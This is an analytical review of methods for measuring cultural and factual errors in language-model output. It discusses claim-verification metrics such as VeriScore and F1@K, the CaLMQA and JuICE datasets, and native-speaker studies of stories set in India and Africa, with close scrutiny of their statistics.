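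Song and colleagues discuss a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. VeriScore labelled it unsupported. The researchers searched extensively and found no evidence for or against it. The supported claims they examined read like encyclopedia sentences, often with close matches in the snippets. They conclude that VeriScore often cannot show whether the model invented an unsupported claim. A custom that people follow but seldom write about would get the same label as one the model made up.

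Explanations are hard to verify even when their parts are well documented. One extracted claim is that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A search can confirm the victory and the reputation without confirming that one strengthened the other. Claims from the lay explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's, and longer claims are more likely to be inconclusive. Cultural questions are often about why people do something, so their answers probably contain many causal claims like the one about Norris.

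The human labels were fairly consistent. On the 50 claims that all three annotators labeled, they agreed unanimously 82% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The best low-cost verifier, a fine-tuned Llama 3 model, reached an F1 of 0.84 against the human labels. These labels record whether the snippets support a claim, not whether it is true, so an annotator could follow the rules perfectly and still label a true claim unsupported, or a false one supported because several websites repeat the mistake.

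### Adding length to the score

FActScore measures only precision, so a model can score well by writing very little. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she became queen. VeriScore tries to correct for short answers with F1@K, a formula Song and colleagues took from SAFE.

Let C be the number of claims extracted from a response and S the number supported. K is the number of supported claims that earns full recall. Then:

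- Precision: P = S / C
- Recall: R = the smaller of S / K and 1
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

A model's VeriScore in a domain is its average F1@K over all the prompts. Song and colleagues set K for each domain to the median number of claims extracted per response across all the models, which was 21 for the lay explanations.

Suppose three models explain how people celebrate the Bengali New Year. The table shows the scores for their answers with K = 21 and K = 12.

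| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@21 | F1@12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Medium | 20 | 15 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Long | 40 | 25 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

For the medium answer with K = 21, recall is 15/21 = 0.71, so F1@K is 2 × (0.75 × 0.71) / (0.75 + 0.71) ≈ 0.73. The long answer scores higher despite having three times as many unsupported claims. FActScore would rank the three answers in the opposite order.

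With K = 12, the medium answer ranks first. I chose 12 because about 55% of claims were supported in the human check, and 55% of 21 is roughly 12. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore run with GPT-5 as its main metric, describes K as the median number of *supported* claims, while Song and colleagues use the median number *extracted*. Two projects can therefore report a VeriScore for the same answers and rank them differently. K also depends on which models are compared, so adding a few models that write long answers can lower the scores of the rest.

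Song and colleagues acknowledge that the formula favours long answers. In their benchmark of 16 models, one version of GPT-3.5 averaged 43.5 with about 9 sentences per response, while another averaged 56.0 with about 16. Song and colleagues attribute the lower score to lost recall.

Model rankings also vary with the task. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.82 between lay explanations and history answers but only 0.39 between biographies and general conversations. A model's score on biographies is a poor guide to how well it would answer questions about customs.

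### CaLMQA's questions

CaLMQA supplies questions of that kind. It exists in two versions that differ in size, definition and method of evaluation.

| | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Culturally specific questions | 1,471 | 51,700 |
| Languages | 23 | 23 |
| What makes a question culturally specific | People from cultures associated with its language are the only ones, or the likelier ones, to ask it | It refers to concepts unique to one or a few cultures, or its answer depends on the cultural or regional context |
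| Evaluation | Surface checks in most languages, human ratings in five | Factuality, relevance and surface quality |

For the first version of *CaLMQA*, Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2024) collected questions in two ways. In 11 languages with busy question-and-answer websites, such as German, Korean and Hindi, they and paid workers selected 923 questions that people had posted. In 12 others, including Fijian, Kirundi and Wolof, they hired 29 native speakers to write 548 more. Each question had to need a long answer, be something a native speaker might ask, and have an objective answer. Requiring an objective answer makes checking possible but excludes matters on which people within a culture disagree.

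The 2024 definition was loose enough to admit an English question about why video-game companies were laying off so many workers. The definition that Arora, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) adopted for the second version would probably exclude that question but fits ones such as why the first king of Burundi was called Ntare, or "lion". Each result therefore needs to be interpreted using the definition from its own version.

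Both versions compare culturally specific questions with culturally agnostic ones, whose meaning and answer stay much the same everywhere. The agnostic questions in the 2024 version were 51 questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, which Arora and colleagues had translated into the other 22 languages. In the 2025 version, Arora and colleagues found more factual errors in answers to culturally specific questions than in answers to agnostic ones.

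Some of that gap may come from the kinds of fact involved. All 12 of the annotators' complaints about wrong dates, names and events in the 2024 answers concerned culturally specific questions. One annotator pointed out that an answer dated the launch of India's Nifty stock index to 1995 instead of 1996. The agnostic questions were more often about health and science, where an answer may contain no dates or names. Claim verification could also exaggerate such a gap, because it counts a true statement about a little-documented custom against the model, just like a false one.

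Answers to agnostic questions also did better in the 2024 human ratings, which don't depend on search results. Their odds of receiving a higher rating were about twice those of answers to culturally specific questions. Arora and colleagues express this as a 67% chance of a higher rating, but their statistical model estimates an odds ratio, so "about twice the odds" is the safer reading. Claude 3 Opus received the top ratings for 56% of its agnostic answers and 32% of its culturally specific ones.

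### Omissions and the ratings of native speakers

The same human study tests whether native speakers care most about factual accuracy. Arora and colleagues took 10 culturally specific and 10 culturally agnostic questions in each of five languages (English, German, Hindi, Fijian and Kirundi). Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral-8x22B each answered every question, giving 300 answers. One native speaker per language marked mistakes in each answer, assessed its factual accuracy, noted important omissions and rated it on a five-point scale from "unusable" to "excellent".

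Arora and colleagues then used marginal R² to test how well each kind of problem predicted the ratings. Marginal R² is the share of the variation in ratings that a predictor accounts for, leaving aside differences between annotators. It was 0.740 for omissions and 0.560 for factual errors.

Each figure comes from a separate model with a single predictor. The two figures add up to more than 1, so the predictors must overlap considerably, presumably because many poor answers were both wrong and incomplete. The study therefore can't show how much omissions matter after accounting for factual errors. It also had only five annotators, one of whom was an author of the paper. Each judged both the omissions and the overall quality, so someone who disliked an answer may have been quicker to find gaps in it.

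Failed answers may also account for some of the difference. Across the whole dataset, 31% of Mixtral's replies to questions in low-resource languages contained phrases such as "sorry" or "understand", often because the model couldn't understand the question. Such a reply makes no false statement about Burundi but omits everything the user wanted, and an annotator would surely rate it badly. Omissions would then predict ratings better than errors even if annotators cared equally about both in answers that addressed the question. The exact gap between 0.740 and 0.560 therefore deserves little weight. The finding that omissions matter a great deal is better supported, because annotators also mentioned completeness when explaining their rankings. One praised GPT-4 Turbo for covering everything a beginner needs to know to play the card game Teen Patti.

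Precision covers only statements in the text, so it doesn't measure omissions. The recall term in F1@K compares the number of supported claims in a response with a target, K, regardless of which claims they are. One CaLMQA question asks how Burundi held the funerals of its kings. An answer could give 21 well-documented facts about the kings' names, reigns and wars, get full recall at K = 21, and never describe a funeral. VeriScore wouldn't penalize the digression either, because, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't assess whether claims are relevant to the question.

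Measuring recall properly would require a list of what a good answer must include. The forum replies collected for the 2024 version could help in 11 languages, although a popular reply may leave things out too. Arora and colleagues could afford to collect answers for only one of the 12 low-resource languages, Kirundi.

### Outside English

In 2024 Arora and colleagues checked whether each of their models' answers was in the language of the question and free of long repetitions. They did not apply FActScore or VeriScore, regarding such metrics as limited to English, and noted that nobody had developed measures of correctness for multilingual text. Claude 3 Opus passed both checks 95% of the time. Llama-3-70B passed 21% of the time, mainly because it kept replying in English. The language check was unavailable for four languages because the software identified none of the test questions in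 Balochi, Hiligaynon or Papiamento and usually misidentified Kirundi as the closely related Kinyarwanda.

Claim verification requires more from the software. The extractor has to interpret the answer, the search engine find relevant pages, and the verifier check the answer against them. Errors at each step may be more common in some languages than in others, so scores from different languages aren't directly comparable.

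Suppose a model writes 100 claims in English and 100 in another language, and 80 are true in each case. The verification system never accepts a false claim, but it finds support for 90% of the true claims in English and only 50% of those in the other language. The model's precision scores would be 72% in English and 40% in the other language, even though it was equally accurate in both. Ranking models within one language is safer because their claims are checked against the same limited evidence, though a model that writes mostly about well-documented topics would still have an advantage.

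A verifier restricted to sources in Afar, a language spoken in Ethiopia, Djibouti and Eritrea, would have almost no text to check claims against. Arora and colleagues count a language as low-resource if Google Translate doesn't support it or if it has no Wikipedia of its own. Afar had no Wikipedia, and most models answered Afar questions in Afar less than a third of the time.

Thin coverage is a problem within English Wikipedia as well. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker knowledge of rare subjects, which is probably the main reason. But obscure people also tend to have shorter pages, which support fewer true statements. The score can't separate the two causes, and a regional custom may be as thinly documented as an obscure person.

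Translating answers into English gives the verifier much more text to search, but it can also introduce mistakes. When Llama-3-70B received the Kirundi question about royal funerals, it mistranslated the question as one about the significance of drums in Burundian culture and answered that instead. If a translation step made the same kind of mistake, the verifier would check claims that the original answer never made. Better translation would reduce this risk, but it wouldn't help with facts that nobody has written down in English.

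Some answers are also correct in one place and wrong in another. Many multilingual question sets are translated from English, which works only if each question keeps the same meaning and answer in every language. The 2025 definition of a culturally specific question includes questions whose answers vary by region. FActScore's assumption that the source contains no conflicting information fails for these questions, because accurate pages about different countries will give different answers.

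A parent in Osaka might ask, in Japanese, when the school year begins. If a model replies "September" instead of April, the extractor may produce the claim that the school year begins in September, and a search will find plenty of pages that support it for other countries. Song and colleagues show the extractor the user's question and tell it to include details of place. This should prevent the mistake when the question mentions Japan, but people asking about their own country often have no reason to name it.

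## What native readers mark as wrong

To measure how often either probe is wrong, researchers need texts in which local readers have already marked the errors. *JuICE* provides 1,050 such texts with 7,470 error spans. Native speakers approved every span, but language models proposed more than half of them, which affects what kinds of error the collection contains.

### Collecting the spans

The researchers chose three everyday uses of a chatbot: writing stories, suggesting creative ideas and giving practical advice. They rewrote some of BLEnD's questions about everyday life into 20 story prompts and 20 requests for ideas, and used the same 40 for every country. The advice questions came from CultureBank, with 10 for each country except Bangladesh, which had only five, so each model answered those twice.

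The four countries are the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The last three appear in both English and their main language, making seven settings. In every setting, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and a large Qwen3 model each wrote 50 responses, with a limit of 400 words. Much stronger models now exist, so the number of errors per response is weak evidence about the best current systems.

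Another model, gpt-oss-120b, then corrected grammar, spelling and punctuation in the three models' writing before the readers saw it, so that small slips would not dominate the marking. This worked poorly in Bengali, where 59.9% of the errors readers found were still mechanical language errors. The proofreading model may have missed mistakes in Bengali or added new ones.

The researchers recruited 44 native speakers, 14 in Bangladesh and 10 in each of the other countries. Two of them independently read each response. They highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, explained why, and rated its seriousness as high, medium or low. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 separately did the same task.

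In a second round, the two readers of each response checked each other's marks, and both checked the marks a model had made. A mark was kept only if everyone who checked it agreed that it was an error, so two native speakers agreed on every span in the final set.

Gemini 3.1 Pro then rewrote the explanations in consistent English, adjusted the span boundaries and merged overlapping marks about the same problem. The researchers reviewed 200 rewritten marks and found that the model had added details to two. They also reviewed 50 of its decisions on whether to merge a pair of marks, and agreed with all of them.

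### Eight kinds of error

The annotators described errors in their own words, and the researchers sorted the errors afterwards. The researchers adapted the five cultural categories from the dimensions that Qadri and colleagues drew from their South Asian workshops.

| Category | Type | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | A mechanical mistake in grammar, spelling or vocabulary |
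| Implicit linguistic error | Thick | Wording that has the wrong tone or formality, or sounds unnatural |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | A false statement about a culture that someone can check |
| Cultural incoherence | Thick | Real cultural elements in a combination or setting that feels unnatural |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | A practice presented as more widespread, more restricted or more uniform than it is |
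| Cultural connotation error | Thick | A mistake about what something symbolises or the feelings it carries |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | The absence of context that the response needs to be complete |
| Logical error | Neither | A failure of reasoning unrelated to language or culture |

The researchers labelled some errors by hand, and Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the rest using these as examples. On a sample of 191 errors, the model agreed with human labels at a kappa of 0.56, while people agreed with each other at 0.59. Neither figure is high, but the sample is too small to separate them, so the model seems to be about as reliable as a second person.

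Some of the disagreement probably comes from the categories. One response listed Indonesia's minority religions but left out Confucianism and Catholicism. *JuICE* counts this as missingness and therefore as thick, although anyone can look up the six religions the Indonesian government recognises. It counts a scene in an American story, in which a city bus driver directs other buses by shouting, as an inaccuracy and therefore as thin, although part of the complaint is that the scene feels unrealistic.

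The thick share is therefore the share of errors that fall into certain categories, and some of those errors would be easy to look up. It may still be more reliable than the kappas suggest. The kappas cover the full set of categories, so they count it as a disagreement when one person labels an error as incoherence and another labels it as connotation, even though both categories are thick.

### How many errors people found

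The next table shows the average number of marks per response in the first round, the share of people's marks that the other reader accepted, and the spans in the final set.

| Setting | Human marks | Gemini 3 Pro marks | GPT-5.1 marks | Human marks accepted | Spans kept | Thick share of spans kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 2.44 | 1.55 | 1.65 | 64% | 661 | 50.2% |
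| South Korea, Korean | 1.93 | 4.90 | 3.13 | 79% | 1,107 | 41.7% |
| South Korea, English | 2.02 | 4.80 | 2.49 | 82% | 1,009 | 40.2% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 3.46 | 3.88 | 3.78 | 72% | 1,237 | 38.3% |
| Indonesia, English | 2.02 | 4.38 | 2.29 | 76% | 907 | 45.1% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 2.92 | 9.47 | 6.57 | 87% | 1,734 | 35.6% |
| Bangladesh, English | 1.00 | 4.99 | 2.91 | 73% | 815 | 40.2% |

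*JuICE* reports an average of 2.26 human-identified errors per response in its summary of the final dataset. But that figure is the mean of the first-round human counts in the table, before anyone had validated or merged the marks. Dividing it by the 7.1 spans per response in the final set would therefore give the wrong share of spans identified by people.

The 2.26 also seems to be the count for one reader and not for both together. The American figures show why. If 2.44 covered both readers, the number of accepted marks per response would be

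2.44 × 0.64 + 1.55 × 0.84 + 1.65 × 0.86 ≈ 4.29.

At that rate, 150 responses would yield about 643 spans even if no two marks overlapped, but the final set has 661. With 2.44 marks per response from each of two readers, the total is about 732 marks, which is enough to produce 661 spans.

On this reading, people made about 4,700 marks in the first round, of which about 3,600 remained. If none of these were duplicates, people found 48% of the final spans. The true share should be somewhat lower because the researchers merged duplicates.

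A second estimate uses the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge, which the researchers report for all the spans and for the human-found spans separately. By the definitions of precision and recall, the size of the reference set is the number of flagged passages times precision divided by recall. The judge flagged the same passages in both comparisons, so that number cancels out:

Human share ≈ (0.178 / 0.48) / (0.480 / 0.574) ≈ 0.44.

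The 0.178 is the precision implied by an F1 of 0.26 and a recall of 0.48 on the spans that humans found. The calculation assumes one-to-one matches, which may not always hold, but 44% is still below the ceiling of 48%.

People therefore found somewhat under half of the errors without help, including some that the models also found, and only the models found the rest. People's share differs greatly between settings. They found at most about 71% of the American spans and 27% of the English-language spans for Bangladesh.

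The two estimates also suggest that readers of the same response seldom marked the same error. About 3,600 surviving marks correspond to roughly 3,300 distinct errors, so only about 300 marks would be duplicates. That number is very rough because it is a small difference between two estimates. If it is even approximately right, one reader's list of errors is far from complete, and two readers and two models together probably missed some too. *JuICE* calls the collection conservative and does not claim that it includes every error.

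### Why people accepted more of the models' marks

Validators accepted between 64% and 87% of another person's marks, depending on the setting, and between 84% and 93% of the models' marks. The models may have been better at finding cultural errors, but other explanations fit these numbers at least as well.

One is that the models tended to propose errors that are easy to confirm. A validator can check a misspelling in a moment, while a complaint about the mood of a scene invites argument. People accepted fewer of each other's marks where more of the human-found errors were thick:

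| Setting | Thick share of human-found errors | Human marks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 69.7% | 64% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 48.1% | 72% |
| South Korea, Korean | 44.8% | 79% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 36.1% | 87% |

This pattern comes from only four settings, which also differ in language and annotators. The kind of error also can't fully explain how often validators accepted the marks. Gemini's errors were thick much more often than GPT-5.1's, yet validators accepted an average of 89% of the marks on Gemini's output and 90% of those on GPT-5.1's.

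Validators may also have deferred to the models. A language model can give a confident, well-written reason for almost any complaint, and a reader who has just missed an error may doubt their own judgment. Mixing some invented errors in with the real marks would have shown how often validators accepted false ones. Without such a test, a high acceptance rate could mean either that the marks were good or that the validators tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

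One person checked each human mark, while two checked each model mark. If the published rates average individual verdicts, and each validator accepted 89% of the model marks, both validators could have accepted anywhere from 78% to 89% of them. The average acceptance rate for human marks was 76%, so the difference in the share accepted by every validator might be as small as two percentage points.

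Even a large difference would show only that people agreed with what the models marked, not how many errors the models missed.

### Who finds thick errors

Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, 39.2% of those Gemini 3 Pro found and 23.9% of those GPT-5.1 found. *JuICE* interprets this as evidence that people are more sensitive to errors that require cultural interpretation.

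Part of the gap between people and Gemini comes from the settings in which each found errors. Bengali responses, which contain many mechanical mistakes, supplied about 28% of Gemini's accepted marks and 21% of people's. American responses, where people marked mostly thick errors, supplied about 13% of people's accepted marks and 4% of Gemini's. If people's marks had been spread across the settings as Gemini's were, their thick share would have been roughly 43%, which would shrink the gap with Gemini from seven percentage points to about four. The gap with GPT-5.1 would still be around 20 points, so the setting explains little of it.

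The way the errors were described may also matter, because Gemini 3.1 Pro chose each category partly from the explanation that came with the mark. If a model and a reader mark the same words for the same reason, but the model cites a rule of usage and the reader writes that the phrase sounds odd, the two marks could receive different labels. The rewriting step should have reduced such differences but may not have removed them.

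Thick errors were a lower share of Gemini's marks, at 39.2%, but it made so many marks that this amounts to as many as 1,800 thick errors before merging, compared with up to about 1,700 for the two people together. So Gemini did find thick errors, at least by the standard of what validators would accept. Its recall of 0.48 on human-found errors suggests that it would often miss the ones people found.

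### Stories set in India

A single dataset can reflect its annotators' habits and its designers' choices, so it helps to compare it with studies that used other prompts, models and categories. In *TALES*, Bhagat, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) examined stories set in India. First, 24 people at an Indian academic institution read GPT-4 stories about festivals, weddings, childhood and daily life in their own regions. Nine discussed the stories in small groups, and 15 commented individually. The researchers sorted the comments into seven categories.

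Four of these closely resemble categories in *JuICE*: cultural inaccuracy, factual error, linguistic inaccuracy and logical error. The others are unlikely scenarios, clichés and oversimplification. In one story, a school's morning assembly opened with a dhol, a large drum, which a participant considered possible but very unlikely. Another described filter coffee as a staple of every South Indian household, although many people there prefer tea. A third mentioned "Kolkata fish curry" where a local writer would name the dish. One participant concluded, "I would say the writer is not from India".

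Clichés and oversimplification are nearly opposite faults. A cliché overuses the details that outsiders associate with a place, while an oversimplification replaces a local detail with a general one. Telling a model to include more Indian culture could therefore reduce oversimplification but make clichés worse.

No category covers missing context, perhaps partly because asking people to highlight words directs their attention to what the story contains.

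For the main study, Bhagat and colleagues recruited 108 native speakers from 71 cities, towns and villages. Each read five stories written for their own region, some in English and some in one of 13 Indian languages. They marked 2,925 errors in 540 stories by six models, with at least one in 88% of the stories. The readers categorized each error themselves, whereas a model assigned most of the categories for *JuICE*.

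That is about one error every five sentences, while an individual reader for *JuICE* made about one mark every 14 sentences. The difference does not show that models write worse about India, because the Indian stories had no proofreading step, which leaves more linguistic errors to find. Much of the other collection is also ideas and advice, which may contain many short lines with little to object to.

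Stories in Indian languages with a moderate amount of online text had 56% more errors than English stories, and those in languages with little online text had four times as many. Most of the additional errors were linguistic. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.7 and 0.4, respectively. Bhagat and colleagues attribute this fall to vaguer stories, with fewer references to local details such as food, clothing and customs.

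A model can reduce its cultural errors by saying less about the culture. Llama 3.3 had the fewest errors per story, at 3.5, but also the fewest cultural references, at 45.7. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 3.9 errors and 87.1 references. Ranking the models by errors alone would put Llama first, even though readers rated its stories 3.3 out of 5 for relatability and Gemini's 4.1.

Within India, stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people contained about one more error than stories set in cities of over a million. The statistical effect was small, but it appeared in five of the six models, and a test that treats India as a single culture would miss it.

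### Knowing a fact and writing it wrongly

Bhagat and colleagues also asked whether models made these errors because they lacked the knowledge. They turned the readers' marks into TALES-QA, a set of stand-alone questions about facts the models had got wrong in their stories. On average, models answered 76.9% correctly in English and 59.8% in Indian languages. The researchers conclude that a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the errors and that models often fail to apply what they know when writing a story.

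One of the early GPT-4 stories, for example, presented khakhra, a Gujarati snack that people usually eat ready-made, as a freshly cooked breakfast. A model might describe khakhra correctly when asked directly what it is, yet still have a grandmother cook it at dawn because a warm kitchen suits the scene and the story prompt doesn't mention how people usually eat it.

The evidence for this conclusion is stronger in English than in Indian languages. *JuICE* lists the questions as multiple choice, so some correct answers will be guesses. If each question had four options and models guessed whenever they did not know the answer, 76.9% accuracy in English would mean that they knew about 69% of the answers. The 59.8% accuracy in Indian languages would mean that they knew about 46%, less than half.

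An average across models also doesn't show whether the model that made a particular error could answer the question about it. Errors of fact are much easier to turn into questions than clichés or implausible scenes, so the result probably applies mainly to thin errors. The result still weakens the assumption that a model with a high quiz score will write accurately. Shi and colleagues had noticed the same problem in GPT-4's advice.

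### Five African communities

Ochieng, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cultural Alignment*, studied illustrated stories about managing diabetes in everyday life. The stories were for Hausa readers in Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo readers in Kenya, AmaXhosa readers in South Africa and Xichangana readers in Mozambique. Every story has four short paragraphs, each with a picture. Seven language models wrote the text, in Portuguese for the Xichangana readers and in English for the others.

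The 19 readers belonged to the communities in the stories. They practised on 20 stories for a week and then evaluated 40 each. They marked the words and parts of pictures that influenced their judgment, said whether each one felt connected to their community, and scored every story from 0 to 100. The 18,805 marks include things the models got right, so they are not a count of errors.

The three studies handle readers very differently.

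| | *JuICE* | Bhagat and colleagues | Ochieng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice | 540 stories | 199 illustrated stories |
| Readers | 44 | 108 | 19 |
| Readers per text | 2 | 1 | About 4 |
| Marks | 7,470 errors after validation | 2,925 errors | 18,805 elements, good and bad |
| Response to disagreement | Removal of the mark | None, with one reader per story | Group discussion |

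Ochieng and colleagues held three two-hour discussions in each community. One covered stories on which the readers agreed, another covered stories on which they disagreed, and the last compared the strongest and weakest stories in the whole set. Readers could change their minds or keep their original views. The researchers combined the marks and the discussions into five groups of cultural markers:

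- names, foods, places and other explicit references
- how people carry out everyday practices, such as preparing food
- when and where cultural elements appear
- homes, clinics, markets and other surroundings
- dialect, forms of address and switching between languages

They also identified eight ways a story can go wrong: substitution, norm violation, omission, forced insertion, register conflation, cross-modal inconsistency, stereotyping and hallucination. Cross-modal inconsistency is a mismatch between words and pictures, so it doesn't apply to plain text. Omission resembles cultural missingness, stereotyping resembles the clichés that Indian readers disliked, and register conflation seems close to an implicit linguistic error. Forced insertion seems to mean adding a cultural detail without good reason.

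The main finding also agrees with the other studies. A local name, food or place did not by itself make a story feel right, because readers cared about how it fitted the person, the occasion and the surroundings. Agreement across South Asia, Africa and the four countries in *JuICE* makes it unlikely that thick errors are peculiar to one group of annotators. This agreement is weaker evidence of how common the errors are, because the studies count different things. The African stories are all about diabetes, and Ochieng and colleagues do not assume the same patterns hold for other subjects. The Indian and African studies share an author, Aditya Vashistha, so their methods are not wholly independent.

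### One reader's taste

The BLEnD survey showed that people who live in the same place disagree about what is normal there. A critic could therefore object that an error span may reflect one reader's taste, in which case a probe is correct to pass the text.

Native readers might disagree about some of the marked spans. In a story about a football match, a character in a Seoul sports bar holds a soda. The reader who marked this explained that it is possible but slightly out of place, since beer is by far the usual drink on such occasions. A Korean who doesn't drink might see nothing odd about it.

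The objection is strongest for the American responses. American readers rated about half of their own marks low in seriousness, and the other reader rejected 36% of them. Bengali readers rated only 17% of their marks low, and the other reader rejected 13%. The American readers seem to have marked many small points of style and plausibility that other Americans did not agree were wrong.

*JuICE*'s consensus rule partly answers the objection. It removed about 1,100 of the 4,700 marks that people made, so the most personal complaints had little chance of being kept. But two people are a small sample of a country. If 30% of residents would object to a phrase and one of them marks it, there is a 30% chance that a second reader, chosen at random, will agree and the mark will be kept. For a phrase that 60% would object to, the chance is 60%. When a model proposes the mark, both readers must agree,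 so the chances fall to 9% and 36%.

The rule therefore keeps some minority opinions and discards many majority ones. It works better for the collection as a whole than for any single span, because it keeps widely shared objections more often than rare ones. The data is thus weaker evidence that one particular sentence is wrong than it is for comparisons across thousands of sentences.

The rule also loses knowledge that only one reader has. Suppose a Hindu reader in Bangladesh notices a mistake in the description of a puja, and the other reader is a Muslim who has never attended one. The second reader may reject the mark because they have no reason to accept it. The rule then treats the mark like an eccentric complaint, even though the first reader is right. A majority's mistake about a minority can survive more easily, because two readers from the majority may share it.

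Readers probably rejected marks of thick errors most often, since they rejected more marks in settings where more of the surviving human marks were thick. If so, the final 46.5% understates the thick share of what people originally marked.

The other studies avoid this loss but have different weaknesses. Bhagat and colleagues kept every mark, whether it reflected a reader's unusual knowledge or unusual taste. Their figure of 88% would probably be lower if a second person had to agree. They built their categories from earlier comments, resolving differences by discussion. They deliberately calculated no agreement score for those comments because they considered such judgments inherently subjective. Ochieng and colleagues held discussions in which a reader could explain something that others had missed, which a vote does not allow. However, these discussions took about 30 hours for 199 stories,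 and a persuasive speaker can influence a small group.

None of these methods can capture objections from people the researchers did not recruit. *JuICE* found its annotators mainly through university communities and the recruitment site Prolific, and acknowledges that the errors they marked may be the ones that younger, more educated speakers notice. In South Korea, 80% of the annotators were under 25, as were 71% in Bangladesh and 60% in Indonesia. Only the American group included anyone over 44. All annotators had to be proficient in English, which excluded many residents of the other three countries.

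The balance of men and women also varied. Nine of the 10 Korean annotators were women, while 13 of the 14 Bangladeshi annotators were men. The prompts for both countries cover family life, food and holidays, and men and women may know different things about these topics. Some of the difference between the two countries' marks could therefore come from who did the marking. An older woman in a Bangladeshi village might mark different passages as wrong than these young men did.

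## How the two probes compare with native speakers

*JuICE* ran both probes on texts in which native speakers had already confirmed the marked errors. Norm entailment gives one verdict for a whole response, so the paper could only check whether responses that passed had fewer errors than those that failed. Claim verification flags particular passages, which the paper could compare with the marked ones.

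### Errors in responses that pass norm entailment

The entailment test covered the 210 pieces of advice whose questions came from CultureBank, because only these have a descriptor to check against. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged that 98 of them entailed their descriptor and 112 did not. The advice that passed contained 6.08 error spans on average, compared with 8.63 in the advice that failed.

*JuICE* reports a Mann–Whitney test of this difference, with U = 4,558 and p < 0.05. Pairing every response that passed with every response that failed gives 98 × 112 = 10,976 pairs. U is the number of pairs in which the passing response has more errors, counting each tie as half.

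4,558 / 10,976 ≈ 0.415

In the other 58.5% of pairs, the failing response has more errors. The figure would be 50% if the verdicts were unrelated to errors, so knowing the verdict helps only a little in guessing which of two responses has more of them.

Multiplying the number of responses by the average number of errors in each gives about 596 errors in the passing responses (98 × 6.08) and 967 in the failing ones (112 × 8.63), so 38% of all the errors are in text that passed. Discarding every failing response would remove 53% of the texts and 62% of the errors, while discarding the same number of texts at random would remove about 53% of the errors.

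Even this modest advantage is less certain than the p-value of about 0.03 (U = 4,558) suggests. The test assumes that the 210 responses are independent, but they answer only 35 different questions, and answers to the same question probably tend to share verdicts and errors.

The gap also appears in only five of the seven combinations of country and language, with the American responses and the English responses about Korea as the exceptions. Two exceptions are not surprising with 30 responses in each combination. Language could also account for part of the overall gap. Bengali responses in the full collection average 11.6 errors, compared with 4.4 for American ones. If Bengali responses failed the entailment test more often, the failing group would have more errors even if the verdicts were unrelated to the number of errors within each language.

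Mistakes by the judge could hide a stronger relationship. Suppose one in five verdicts is wrong in each group, roughly the rate *CultureForest* found for strong judges, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the number of errors in a response. Responses that truly entail their descriptor would then average 5.2 errors, and those that do not, 9.5. A perfect judge would separate the groups better, but the responses it passed would still average about five errors.

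### Turning a story into claims

Claim verification needed more adaptation, because Song and colleagues designed VeriScore's extractor to skip fiction and advice. *JuICE* uses a new prompt that asks for the cultural facts or assumptions a sentence implies about a country, and the shortest phrase that implies each one. The prompt includes five worked examples for each country.

One example is the sentence "She hurried downstairs where her mother had made paratha and lentil soup." It yields three claims about Bangladesh:

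- Paratha is a common breakfast food (from "paratha").
- Lentil soup is a common breakfast food (from "lentil soup").
- Multi-storey houses are common (from "hurried downstairs").

This approach extracts far more claims from stories than VeriScore does. The extractor found 15,134 claims in 9,957 of the collection's 33,621 sentences, an average of 0.45 per sentence across the whole collection, while VeriScore found 0.03 per sentence in its test stories. The texts differ, but the new prompt probably accounts for most of the increase. The extractor still found no claims in 70% of sentences, so the probe cannot flag errors in them.

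The example also shows how the new extractor can go wrong. The sentence does not mention breakfast. VeriScore's extractor also receives neighbouring sentences, but the new extractor's published prompt contains only the target sentence, so the model has to guess the meal. If the scene took place in the evening, the verifier would check whether Bangladeshis eat paratha at breakfast, which would not show whether paratha suits the scene.

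The claim about houses has a different fault. One family in a story can live in a house with stairs without implying that most families live in such houses. If the verifier finds no evidence that these houses are common, the probe reports an error in a good sentence.

To save money, the researchers used Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model, for both extraction and verification. They first compared its claims with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that Gemma recovered 78.9% of Gemini's claims. The true figure may be lower, because they matched claims using software that measures similarity of meaning, and it can wrongly match two claims that differ only in the name of a dish. The comparison also doesn't measure how many unnecessary claims Gemma added.

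### Wikipedia flags too much and Google too little

The researchers checked every claim against a selection of Wikipedia articles about the country, such as "Culture of Bangladesh" and "Bangladeshi cuisine", and against Google Search results, using the claim as the query. A claim counted as an error if Gemma classified it as unsupported by the evidence.

| | Wikipedia | Google Search |
|---|---|---|
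| Unsupported claims | 11,052 (73%) | 2,958 (20%) |
| Precision | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| F1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Both versions started from the same claims, so the difference between them comes from the evidence. At least 8,094 claims, more than half of the total, failed when checked against Wikipedia but passed when checked against Google.

A true claim fails whenever the chosen articles omit it, and a general article on a country's food cannot list everything people eat at each meal. Part of the 73% may come from the choice of articles, because an article on paratha might mention breakfast even if the one on Bangladeshi cuisine does not.

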